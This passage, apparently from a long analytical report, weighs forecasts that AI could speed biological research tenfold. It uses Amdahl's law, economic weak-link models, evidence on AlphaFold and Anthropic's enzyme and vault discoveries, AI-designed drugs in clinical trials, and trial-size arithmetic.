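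Liang and Amodei also disagree about what the slow tenth is. Liang treats it as human judgment and leaves AI that sets its own goals out of the model. The powerful AI that Amodei describes plans research by itself and thinks 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Liang accepts that an AI thinking 100 times faster could get through a year of successive insights in a few days. If so, experiments, rather than the chain of insights, would cap progress at tenfold, as Amodei argues. Liang's model is most likely to fail, according to Liang, if AI can learn while it works on a task.

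### When unlimited intelligence gives limited output

Amdahl's law assumes that the fast part can never stand in for the slow part. Often it can, to some extent, as when a simulation saves an experiment. Economists describe the in-between cases with a constant-elasticity production function. Here is a version with two inputs of equal weight:

output = (½ × I^r + ½ × X^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

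I is the amount of intelligence and X is the amount of everything else, such as experiments. I, X and output all equal 1 today. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, researchers raise the ratio of intelligence to experiments by σ%.

The table shows what happens to output when intelligence grows and the number of experiments stays fixed.

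| σ | Ten times the intelligence | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 250,000 | no limit |

More intelligence can raise output without limit if σ is 1 or more, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1. The row for σ = 0.5 is Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking and half waiting, where I and X are the speeds of the two halves.

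If the two inputs could replace each other perfectly, so that the two halves of biology simply added up, ten times the intelligence would raise output 5.5 times. The same tenfold improvement in half the work could therefore raise output by 30% or by 450%, depending on how easily one input can replace the other, which nobody has measured for biology.

How far the elasticity of substitution falls below 1 also matters. At 0.9, output has a ceiling, but it is 512 times today's level, far above a forecast of tenfold progress. A sceptic therefore has to show that experiments are hard to replace, not just that they are necessary.

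### Weak links in the whole economy

The most detailed argument that the factors limiting the returns to intelligence are hard to replace concerns the whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a large set of essential tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Slow tasks are "weak links" that hold down total output, which stays finite even if the output of some other tasks becomes infinite.

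Firms automate a task when a machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in Jones and Tonetti's estimate. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Amodei's "routing around" would likewise have to let machines take over new tasks, such as animal testing, that now have to be done in the slow physical world.

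Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite a review of studies on how easily firms replace labour with capital, which found an average of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the figure for single tasks must be lower than these, because firms also adapt by changing which tasks they automate. They also note that a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

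They then simulate the future. If automation continues at its past pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but incomes do not become infinite until around 2060. The model breaks down at that point, so the useful result is the delay, which occurs because growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

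These numbers are not settled. Jones and Tonetti call the draft preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT questions to estimate which tasks had been automated, which they describe as a "heroic measurement". The abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more. Tyler Cowen, who co-writes that blog, argued in an August 2023 Bloomberg column that AI would not supercharge the American economy, and Amodei's essay links to the column.

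Other economists disagree even about the next ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement between economists and the heads of AI companies. The blogger Bayesian Investor takes the optimists' side in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones. Jones's fastest scenario has the economy growing 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, arguing that weak links exist but won't last long because automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

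Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, would immediately remove some weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI that does nearly everything a biologist does would choose the hypothesis too. Experiments are a better example of a weak link that would remain.

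Past estimates of σ are also based on machines that could do only some tasks. Computers' share of income fell partly because there were so many tasks firms couldn't use them for. An AI that could do any job a person can do remotely might replace far more labor, so its share could rise. This is reason to doubt that 0.3 applies to powerful AI, but it doesn't give a better estimate.

Slow economic growth wouldn't refute Amodei's forecast for biology. Suppose medical research took 2% of the economy's spending. With σ at 0.5, unlimited medical research would raise total output by only about 2%, though it might end several diseases. This calculation ignores the extra work healthier people could do, but output figures mostly leave out the benefit of longer, healthier lives. The economists' model is more relevant to Amodei's forecast when applied to research itself, where Jones and Tonetti also assume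 weak links.

Weak links slow progress more than they slow harm. Jones points out that breaking one link can damage the whole chain, for instance if someone uses an AI that is good at programming to hack the financial system. Liang reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that attacks using existing knowledge need few new insights.

### Where an extra genius is worth most

Returns to intelligence also depend on which questions the geniuses get. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models a manager who sends questions either to routine workers, who extend existing knowledge, or to geniuses, who work out new answers. Let d be a question's distance from existing knowledge. A routine worker's answer is worth 1 − d/q, and nothing once d passes q. A genius's answer is worth 1 − ηd², where η (eta) is how costly new thinking is.

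With q = 0.25 and η = 1, the routine worker's answer to an easy question (d = 0.05) is worth 0.80 and the genius's almost 1, so the genius adds 0.20. At d = 0.25, the routine answer is worthless and the genius adds 0.94. Beyond that, the genius's advantage slowly shrinks because new thinking gets harder. Scarce geniuses therefore do the most good on questions just past the point where ordinary expertise fails.

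Agrawal and colleagues then add unlimited AI geniuses to their model. At first, these answer questions that nobody had time for and take over the human geniuses' questions that are closer to existing knowledge, leaving people the most distant ones. Later, if AI is efficient enough, it replaces the routine workers as well. People keep the most distant questions because the researchers assume that AI is no better than human geniuses at new thinking. If AI is better, as Amodei assumes, people would lose that advantage.

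The model can't show how fast science would progress, because its geniuses answer every question by thought alone and their answers do not add to the stock of knowledge for the next question. Elsewhere, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Agrawal and Gans write that an AI's solution may be persuasive on paper and then fail in use because of poor data, governance or human factors, so organisations will need pilots, audits and controlled comparisons. Amodei may not object to this, since he says the closest economic work to his question is on general-purpose technologies and the intangible investments that firms make to benefit from them.

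### What to measure

Laboratories could collect data now that would narrow several of these disagreements. The simplest would be a time log for a representative sample of biology projects, showing which weeks went to thinking and which to waiting for cells, animals, equipment or permission. Researchers could then use Amdahl's law to calculate the maximum speed-up. A project that spends half its time waiting could not go more than twice as fast unless AI changed the experiments themselves.

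Laboratories could give the same question to human teams and to AI, and count the rounds of experiments each needs to reach an answer that holds up. This comes closest to measuring the returns to intelligence, because each round takes the same time for both. Repeating the test with stronger models would show whether the number of rounds keeps falling or levels off, which is what Amodei and the LessWrong commenter disagree about.

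Reports of faster research should also distinguish between how long each project takes and how many projects finish in a given period. A company that starts five times as many projects can truthfully announce five times as many results, even if no project finishes sooner.

The share of research budgets spent on AI as it gets cheaper would help show how easily AI can substitute for experiments. If laboratories use far more AI and its share still falls, as happened with computers, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is probably below 1. A rising share is harder to interpret, because it could mean that AI is replacing experiments or only that laboratories have found more kinds of thinking to hand over to it. Telling these apart would require tracking spending on a fixed set of tasks.

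Software is the earliest test, since programmers don't have to wait for animal experiments. Liang cites 2025 records from the company Faros AI, covering more than 10,000 developers, which show that people wrote more code with AI but their companies didn't deliver software any faster. There seems to be a weak link somewhere after the coding. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so newer records of the same kind would show whether companies have overcome it.

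## What AlphaFold and later AI systems have done to the speed of research

AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one step of biology much faster. Google DeepMind released the most important version, AlphaFold 2, in July 2021, and its developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Economists now have several years of data to study whether the rest of biology sped up too.

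### What AlphaFold takes in and gives out

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape affects what the protein does and where a drug could attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape of one protein by experiment takes months to years and costs $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Biologists have the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, but experiments have revealed the shapes of fewer than 0.1% of them.

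AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence, along with the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably sit close together in the folded protein, and many such pairs narrow down the possible shapes. AlphaFold then predicts each amino acid's three-dimensional position, with a confidence score.

Three conditions made the problem tractable:

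- Developers had a large, clean databank. Biologists have deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank since the 1970s, and since the 1990s they have had to do so to publish in journals. It holds about 130,000 different protein structures found by experiment.
- The output was well defined. A structure is a set of coordinates, so a computer can measure how wrong each prediction is and adjust the model to reduce the error.
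- There was a fair test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a competition called CASP have asked for predictions of structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published. A score of 90 out of 100 counts as equal to an experiment. The winners' average rarely passed 40 before 2018, when the first AlphaFold reached nearly 60. AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

Few other problems in biology meet all three conditions. At $100,000 each, the structures in the databank would have cost about $13 billion, and collecting them took half a century. Amodei lists a shortage of data as one of the limits on progress, but in this case experimenters had removed it before AlphaFold was developed.

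### A faster step and a faster field

Google DeepMind published 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. Biologists could now look up in seconds a shape that might have taken years to find.

Hill and Stein first asked whether AlphaFold changed the number of structures that biologists solved by experiment. They counted 61,638 deposits made in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, and found that the rate barely changed. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so biologists were still starting new experiments, not just finishing old ones.

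They had good reasons to continue. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 proteins that found around 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's usual shape, while a biologist may need the shape it takes when a drug is attached. Habit may also matter, since experts with secure jobs may prefer to keep doing what they trained for.

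AlphaFold did make those experiments easier. In the most common method, biologists fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its shape from the pattern the scattered rays make. This is faster if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before 2021, a protein with no known relative usually had no starting point. By the end of the period, among X-ray structures that had no close relative and reported a starting model, more than half used an AlphaFold prediction.

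To measure effects outside structural biology, Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021 with proteins that did not. The first group made up about 8% of the roughly 550,000 well-documented proteins they studied, and AlphaFold added little to what biologists knew about it. For the second group, AlphaFold supplied a first detailed shape. If research on both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any extra growth in research on the second group was due to AlphaFold.

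| Stage of research | What Hill and Stein measured | Change after July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving X-ray structures | Use of a ready-made starting model for proteins with no known relative | Up 21 percentage points, from just under 50% |
| Experimental structures | Number deposited | Almost unchanged |
| Basic research | Papers on proteins without an earlier structure, relative to the rest | Up 15 to 40% |
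| Early drug research | Published tests of whether small molecules bind to those proteins | No detectable change in three years |

The rise in basic research is real but smaller than it looks. Proteins with a known structure had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers each as those without one, so a 20% rise for the second group would add about a tenth to research on all these proteins together. The increase would be smaller still if some of the new work replaced work on the better-known proteins, and Hill and Stein describe their result as a shift in the direction of research.

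The drug result is weaker evidence, because the numbers are noisy and companies keep many of their tests secret. Drug developers may also be waiting for biologists to work out which of the proteins whose structures are now available matter in disease. If so, that work is now a bottleneck, as finding the structures was before.

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, one of which is spent finding the structure of its target. If AlphaFold eliminates that year, the drug arrives after 11 years, only 9% faster. But if the structure used to be out of reach, AlphaFold makes possible a project that nobody would have started. This leads to more projects, though it may take a decade to lead to more drugs.

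### Why another evaluation found larger gains

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found a more favourable result. They studied about 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures, and compared researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold group submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers, while their laboratories published 5.1% more.

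Results for later steps were mixed. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers received no more clinical citations than before. Patents cited AlphaFold-linked work 23 to 34% more often, about the same gain as for other recent advances in the field.

AlphaFold users submit almost 50% more structures, yet the field's total has stayed flat. One explanation is that the most productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold first. Hill and Stein cite research that found this. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they could not rule it out. They also used citations to identify users, and a biologist can cite AlphaFold without relying on it.

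The two results may also be compatible. AlphaFold-linked papers made up 16% of the publications in the evaluation. If 16% of structural biologists used AlphaFold and each submitted 45% more structures, the total would rise by only about 7%, which is easy to miss in a count that varies from quarter to quarter.

Google DeepMind helped fund the evaluation, though Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods and report. Google DeepMind (2025) then cited the evaluation as suggesting that researchers who use AlphaFold "see an increase of over 40%" in their submissions of novel structures. Readers could easily take this to mean that AlphaFold caused the increase, but the evaluation did not establish that.

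### Systems that propose hypotheses and run experiments

AlphaFold does one task, and a person has to decide which protein to look up and what to do with the answer. Since 2025, developers have built AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps, to do the rest of the work. Stanford University's Biomni, which Anthropic presents as an example of a customer using Claude, combines hundreds of biological databases and programs in one system. In February 2026, Anthropic announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Anthropic representative Jonah Cool told Fortune (2026) that the aim was to take over slow analysis and coordination so that people could make the discoveries.

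Some systems also propose ideas. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025) describes how Google's system suggested an explanation for the way certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The system took two days to reach this explanation, which a team at Imperial College London had reached after about ten years of work but had not yet published.

Comparing the AI's two days with the Imperial team's ten years is a poor way to measure the speed-up, because the team spent much of that decade on experiments. The AI produced a hypothesis, and only the team's earlier experiments showed that it was a good one. The team had also published some of the clues. Still, choosing the right hypothesis first could save a laboratory several rounds of failed experiments.

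OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went further in early 2026 by connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The model designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the companies reported that the protein cost 40% less to make. The task suited robots because it consisted of mixing liquids and reading off a number.

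Most laboratory work is less regular. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial, told CNN that AI would need robots that could do the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" a good student does almost by instinct, and that robotics was not close to this. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* includes his remarks in its coverage of a prominent 2026 AI result in biology.

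### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the discovery that Amodei linked to his hopes of curing most diseases. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced a research group with its own laboratory, which the company had formed that spring to find out whether general AI models could make such discoveries systematically.

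The group asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme and filed a report for people to read. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis.

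The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, or ten years of full-time work for one person. So the search went faster mainly because the work could easily be split among hundreds of copies. Nobody had to wait for cells to grow, since other scientists had already sequenced the DNA.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, argue that ordinary search programs would have missed the pattern. Those programs look for features listed in advance, so experts have had to spot anything odd by reading the results themselves. The agents did some of that reading. This bears on Thomas Wolf's objection that AI can answer questions but doesn't come up with them. People chose the enzyme family, but an agent decided that the repeats were worth investigating. The study of CRISPR began in roughly the same way, with repeats that seemed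 worth investigating.

The system, which Anthropic calls ART, comes from unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Its repeats are about 200 DNA letters long, and the virus copies them into separate pieces of RNA during an infection. Anthropic does not know what the system does. CRISPR was at roughly the same stage in the early 2000s, about ten years before researchers edited human cells with it. Amodei wrote that he suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, but Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results did not demonstrate gene editing.

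Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the same enzymes. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which follows a New York Times report, gives his account. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the RNA that goes with them more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Claude found. The group had not published any of this, but Mestre had worked with Claude for three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes.

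Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work and was not accusing it of doing so deliberately. He said his drafts might somehow have reached the model through training, but he thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

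Outsiders cannot settle this from what either side has published. Dated copies of Mestre's drafts would show what his group knew and when. Testing whether the drafts influenced Claude would be harder, but Anthropic could let an independent auditor check the training data for them, or repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything.

Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, counted four senior molecular biologists among the six authors. The first author, Peter Yoon, used to work in Jennifer Doudna's laboratory, which made some of the CRISPR discoveries. Finkelstein thinks AI is very good at searching large amounts of data when experts direct it, and he expects more discoveries like this one.

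If Mestre is right about his own work, the finding is more credible, because two groups noticed the same system, though partly in the same data. The speed-up is also smaller, because biologists would have learned about ART anyway once he published his thesis research. Claude would then have brought the discovery forward by perhaps months.

### Inside Anthropic's laboratory

The laboratory's next big result involved much more physical work, so it better shows which steps take the most time. Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (4 November 2026) is about vaults, hollow barrel-shaped particles that Leonard Rome and Nancy Kedersha discovered in rat cells in 1986. Human cells can contain thousands of them, and nobody knows what they do. Anthropic's team showed that proteins from bacteria, and from viruses that infect bacteria, can also form vaults.

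| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Predicted proteins that Claude searched | 15 billion |
| Genes the team chose for laboratory tests | 44 |
| Proteins it could make and purify | 15 |
| Proteins that formed particles resembling vaults | 7 |
| Particles whose shape cryo-electron microscopy confirmed | 4 |
| Complete three-dimensional structures | 1 |

Claude helped the team cut the time for purifying the particles from three days to 90 minutes, according to Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин*. It also produced a first full model from the microscope images in 34 hours, where the usual analysis might take several weeks. But the final maps took about a week, as Thomas notes in *Des chercheurs ont utilisé Claude pour cartographier une structure cellulaire en 3D*, so the whole analysis was perhaps a few times faster.

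Claude also slowed the team down. It suggested an additive that stopped DNA from getting into the cells, and the resulting two-week delay cancelled the time saved on about five purifications. In the image analysis it skipped a standard step, and the resulting map mixed the particle with its mirror image until the researchers corrected it. Errors like these waste more time in biology than in programming, where a test fails within seconds, because a bad instruction may go unnoticed until the cells fail to grow.

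Outside biologists gave much of the credit to the experiments. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), citing the journal *Science*, reports that Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas was not surprised by the search results, because earlier studies had pointed to such proteins. He thought the real advance was showing in the laboratory that the particles form. Rome, who had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, said it was hard to tell how much was due to Claude and how much to the company's money.

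Mestre complained about this result too. According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), he had been using Claude to write a program that models how similar proteins assemble into vaults in bacteria and viruses, and he found the coincidence suspicious. Anthropic denies that his work influenced its own.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that people still do all the physical work in its laboratory, and adds that the laboratory handles no organisms that can infect humans. The results so far come from skilled biologists advised by AI.

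Anthropic's work closest to making drugs is designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many modern medicines, such as antibodies, work this way. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets with little human help, and more than 20% of the designs worked. The success rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. Most of the targets were standard ones that other designers had studied for years, which makes comparison easier but may also make the models look better than they are. In October the company also reported binders for scorpion toxins. A binder is only a starting point for a drug, which must still be shown to be safe and useful in people.

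### Can AI make up for inexperience?

Beginners often can't recognise bad advice that experienced biologists would catch. A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 tested whether AI could help 153 novices in a real laboratory. The researchers gave one group access to AI models and the other only the internet, and asked both to complete a chain of standard procedures that included growing cells. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group finished the core task (about 4 of 77 people), against 6.6% of the others (about 5 of 76).

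With so few successes, the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on most of the separate procedures, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. The trial shows that models from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in a few weeks. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the result may not hold for the models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with them.

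### More papers, and a study to ignore

Until 2025, the most encouraging evidence of faster research came from a company's laboratories. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that materials scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. It also claimed a 17% rise in new products, which suggested that the gains had lasted through product development. Two prominent MIT economists praised the paper, although nobody outside had checked its figures. In May 2025 MIT said that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, and asked for the paper to be removed from the public archive. Its figures are therefore not evidence that AI speeds up research.

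Studies of published papers cover far more scientists, but their measures are less useful. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026) examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive anyway, so the study does not show that AI tripled anyone's output.

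Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, found a seemingly opposite result. Among papers that used both AI and supercomputers, 16% introduced a new term that later papers adopted, compared with about 5% of papers that used neither. They too warn that stronger researchers may have adopted these tools first. Both findings can be true, because papers can each contain something new and still concentrate in the same few areas.

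AI needs data, so it draws scientists towards questions where data is already plentiful. AlphaFold instead led its users to study less familiar proteins, probably because Google DeepMind had published a predicted structure for almost every known protein, which made the obscure ones as easy to look up as the famous ones. If a million AI researchers work only where the data is already good, they will produce many papers but fewer of the discoveries that Amodei's forecast depends on.

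### Why mathematics has moved faster

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, including results on some famous problems. In its first six months or so, Anthropic's laboratory had announced one enzyme system of unknown function and one new particle structure, along with its work on binders.

Amodei's list of limiting factors implies a gap of this kind. A mathematician needs no animals, cells or patients, and can often check a proof without any new measurement. A model can try an argument, find the mistake and start again within minutes, so faster thinking speeds up almost all of the work.

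But the gap could also exist simply because current models are better at mathematics than at biology. Developers can train models on mathematics by automatically checking millions of answers, which they cannot do for most biological questions. If so, the gap would shrink as models got better at biology, even if experiments took just as long.

Comparing steps within biology is a better way to tell the two explanations apart. The same company's models searched for enzymes in 21 hours, but weeks later scientists still had to do slow experiments to learn what ART does. Predicting a protein's structure now takes little time, but testing a drug against it takes as long as before. In both cases, research sped up where measurements already existed and stayed slow where scientists had to make new ones. This fits the limiting-factors account well, but it doesn't show whether better AI will find ways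 around the slow experiments within a few years, the part of Amodei's argument that his critics doubt most.

Checking is also much easier in mathematics. OpenAI supplied many of the 722 manuscripts with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, and says that results without such a proof could contain errors. Even when Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians must confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and decide whether the result matters. If models keep producing papers at this rate, experts' reading time will limit how much mathematics gains from them.

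Checking a result in biology usually means having another laboratory repeat the work, which takes months. Outside scientists ran blind tests of AlphaFold before its release and have since compared its predictions with many experiments. Anthropic's enzyme paper had not passed peer review when CNN reported on it in October, and the vault paper had not passed as of early November. For the vaults, the company's own microscope images confirm the shape of four particles. For the enzyme, the closest thing to independent confirmation is the work of the Copenhagen biologist who says he found it first.

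## From a promising molecule to an approved treatment

Turning a confirmed discovery into a medicine takes many more steps. Developers must choose a target, usually a protein in the body, and design a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in animals and then in three phases of trials in people. Finally, a regulator decides whether doctors may prescribe it.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time | Share that pass | What AI speeds up or improves |
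|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | Researchers pick a target, then make and refine candidates | 4.5 years | Varies | Most of the design work |
| Animal tests | They check for poisoning and set a first dose | 1 year | 69% | Some predictions of toxicity |
| Phase 1 | A few dozen people take the drug, mainly to test safety | 1.6 years | 52% | The pass rate, probably |
| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients show whether it seems to work | 2.9 years | 29% | Little so far |
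| Phase 3 | Hundreds or thousands of patients take it or a comparison treatment | 3.8 years | 58% | Finding patients, handling data |
| Review | The regulator examines the evidence | About 1 year | 91% | Paperwork |

The figures for the first two stages come from a 2010 estimate by researchers at the drug company Eli Lilly. The trial times are medians from *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), which used records on more than 21,000 compounds. BIO, an American trade group, calculated the remaining pass rates for 2011 to 2020. Multiplying these rates gives about 8%, so roughly one in 13 drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

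Success in animal tests is weak evidence that a drug will work in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* traced 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents and found that a fifth had led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs whose outcome it could establish, only three were new drugs approved for the injury studied.

The stages add up to almost 15 years, not counting the gaps between trials. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi consider Anthropic's claim that its tools could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. The claim covers only design. Cutting that stage from four and a half years to less than six months would bring the total to almost 11 years, making the project about 1.4 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.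 A tenfold gain across the whole process would cut it to about a year and a half.

Clinical trials have not become faster while AI has spread. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), the time from start to end of clinical development fell to 8.9 years in 2024, then rose to 10 in 2025. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), the source of these figures, also found that gaps between trials had grown by three months.

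AI can help with some of this. PharmaVoice cites a McKinsey estimate that AI raises enrolment by 10 to 20%. If that means patients join that much faster, it saves up to three of the 16 months. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports that Tufts University researchers found AI agents could take months off recruitment, monitoring and data analysis in cancer trials. These savings are useful but small in a ten-year process.

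### How AI-designed drugs have done in people

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, most of them at Boston Consulting Group, published the first count of such drugs in 2024. They found 75 molecules that had entered trials since 2015, of which 67 were still in trials in 2023, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Of 24 that had finished phase 1, 21 had succeeded, a much better rate than the usual 40 to 65%. Of ten that had finished phase 2, four had succeeded, close to the 40% that Jayatunga's team took as normal. (BIO's 29% is lower partly because it also counts drugs that companies drop for commercial reasons.)

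With only ten drugs, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. But *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a good explanation for the pattern. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and clears it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the drug's target treats the disease, and even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if its target has little to do with the disease. The researcher Andreas Bender has suggested another reason for the high phase 1 rate: most AI programmes chose targets that were already well understood and less likely to cause safety problems.

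*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer data. AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies had a phase 1 success rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above that of similar companies without AI. Their phase 2 success rate was about the same, and too few had finished phase 3 to judge. The number of AI-enabled programmes was small, and success rates across the industry had not changed. If phase 1 success rose from 52% to 75% for every drug and nothing else changed, about one in nine drugs entering trials would reach the market instead of one in 13, but each would take just as long.

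Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs, has gone further than most AI-designed drugs. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost an average of 20. The result is encouraging because Insilico used AI to choose the drug's target as well as to design the molecule. But each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial was mainly about safety, so a larger one has to confirm the benefit.

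Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics, is further along. In December 2025 Takeda reported that the drug had beaten placebo in two phase 3 trials. Its designers used physics simulations along with machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. It also acts on a protein that an approved psoriasis drug already targeted. Doctors can see within 16 weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared, yet the phase 3 programme took about two years to produce results. Much of that time must have gone on recruiting patients and running the trials.

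As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not cleared any drug designed by AI, according to Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*. Some early AI drug companies have struggled. Fortune (2025) reported that Recursion had shelved several drugs after a merger and that BenevolentAI had left the stock exchange.

### Do trials take so long because most drugs barely work?

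Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows trials, but he blames much of the delay on drugs that don't work very well. He writes that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug that works really well would need a much smaller study and could qualify for accelerated approval. He thinks such a drug could go from start to finish in about a year.

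Statisticians have a standard formula for the size of a trial that measures survival. It gives the number of deaths (or other events, such as heart attacks) that must happen before the result is convincing:

events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln hazard ratio)²

The hazard ratio is the death rate among treated patients divided by the rate in the control group, so 0.8 means the drug cuts the death rate by a fifth. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, and the 4 applies when the two groups are equal in size.

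The table applies the formula to a disease that kills untreated patients at a rate of 20% a year, assuming everyone joins the trial on the same day.

| Hazard ratio | Deaths needed | Time for 1,000 patients | Patients needed for a one-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
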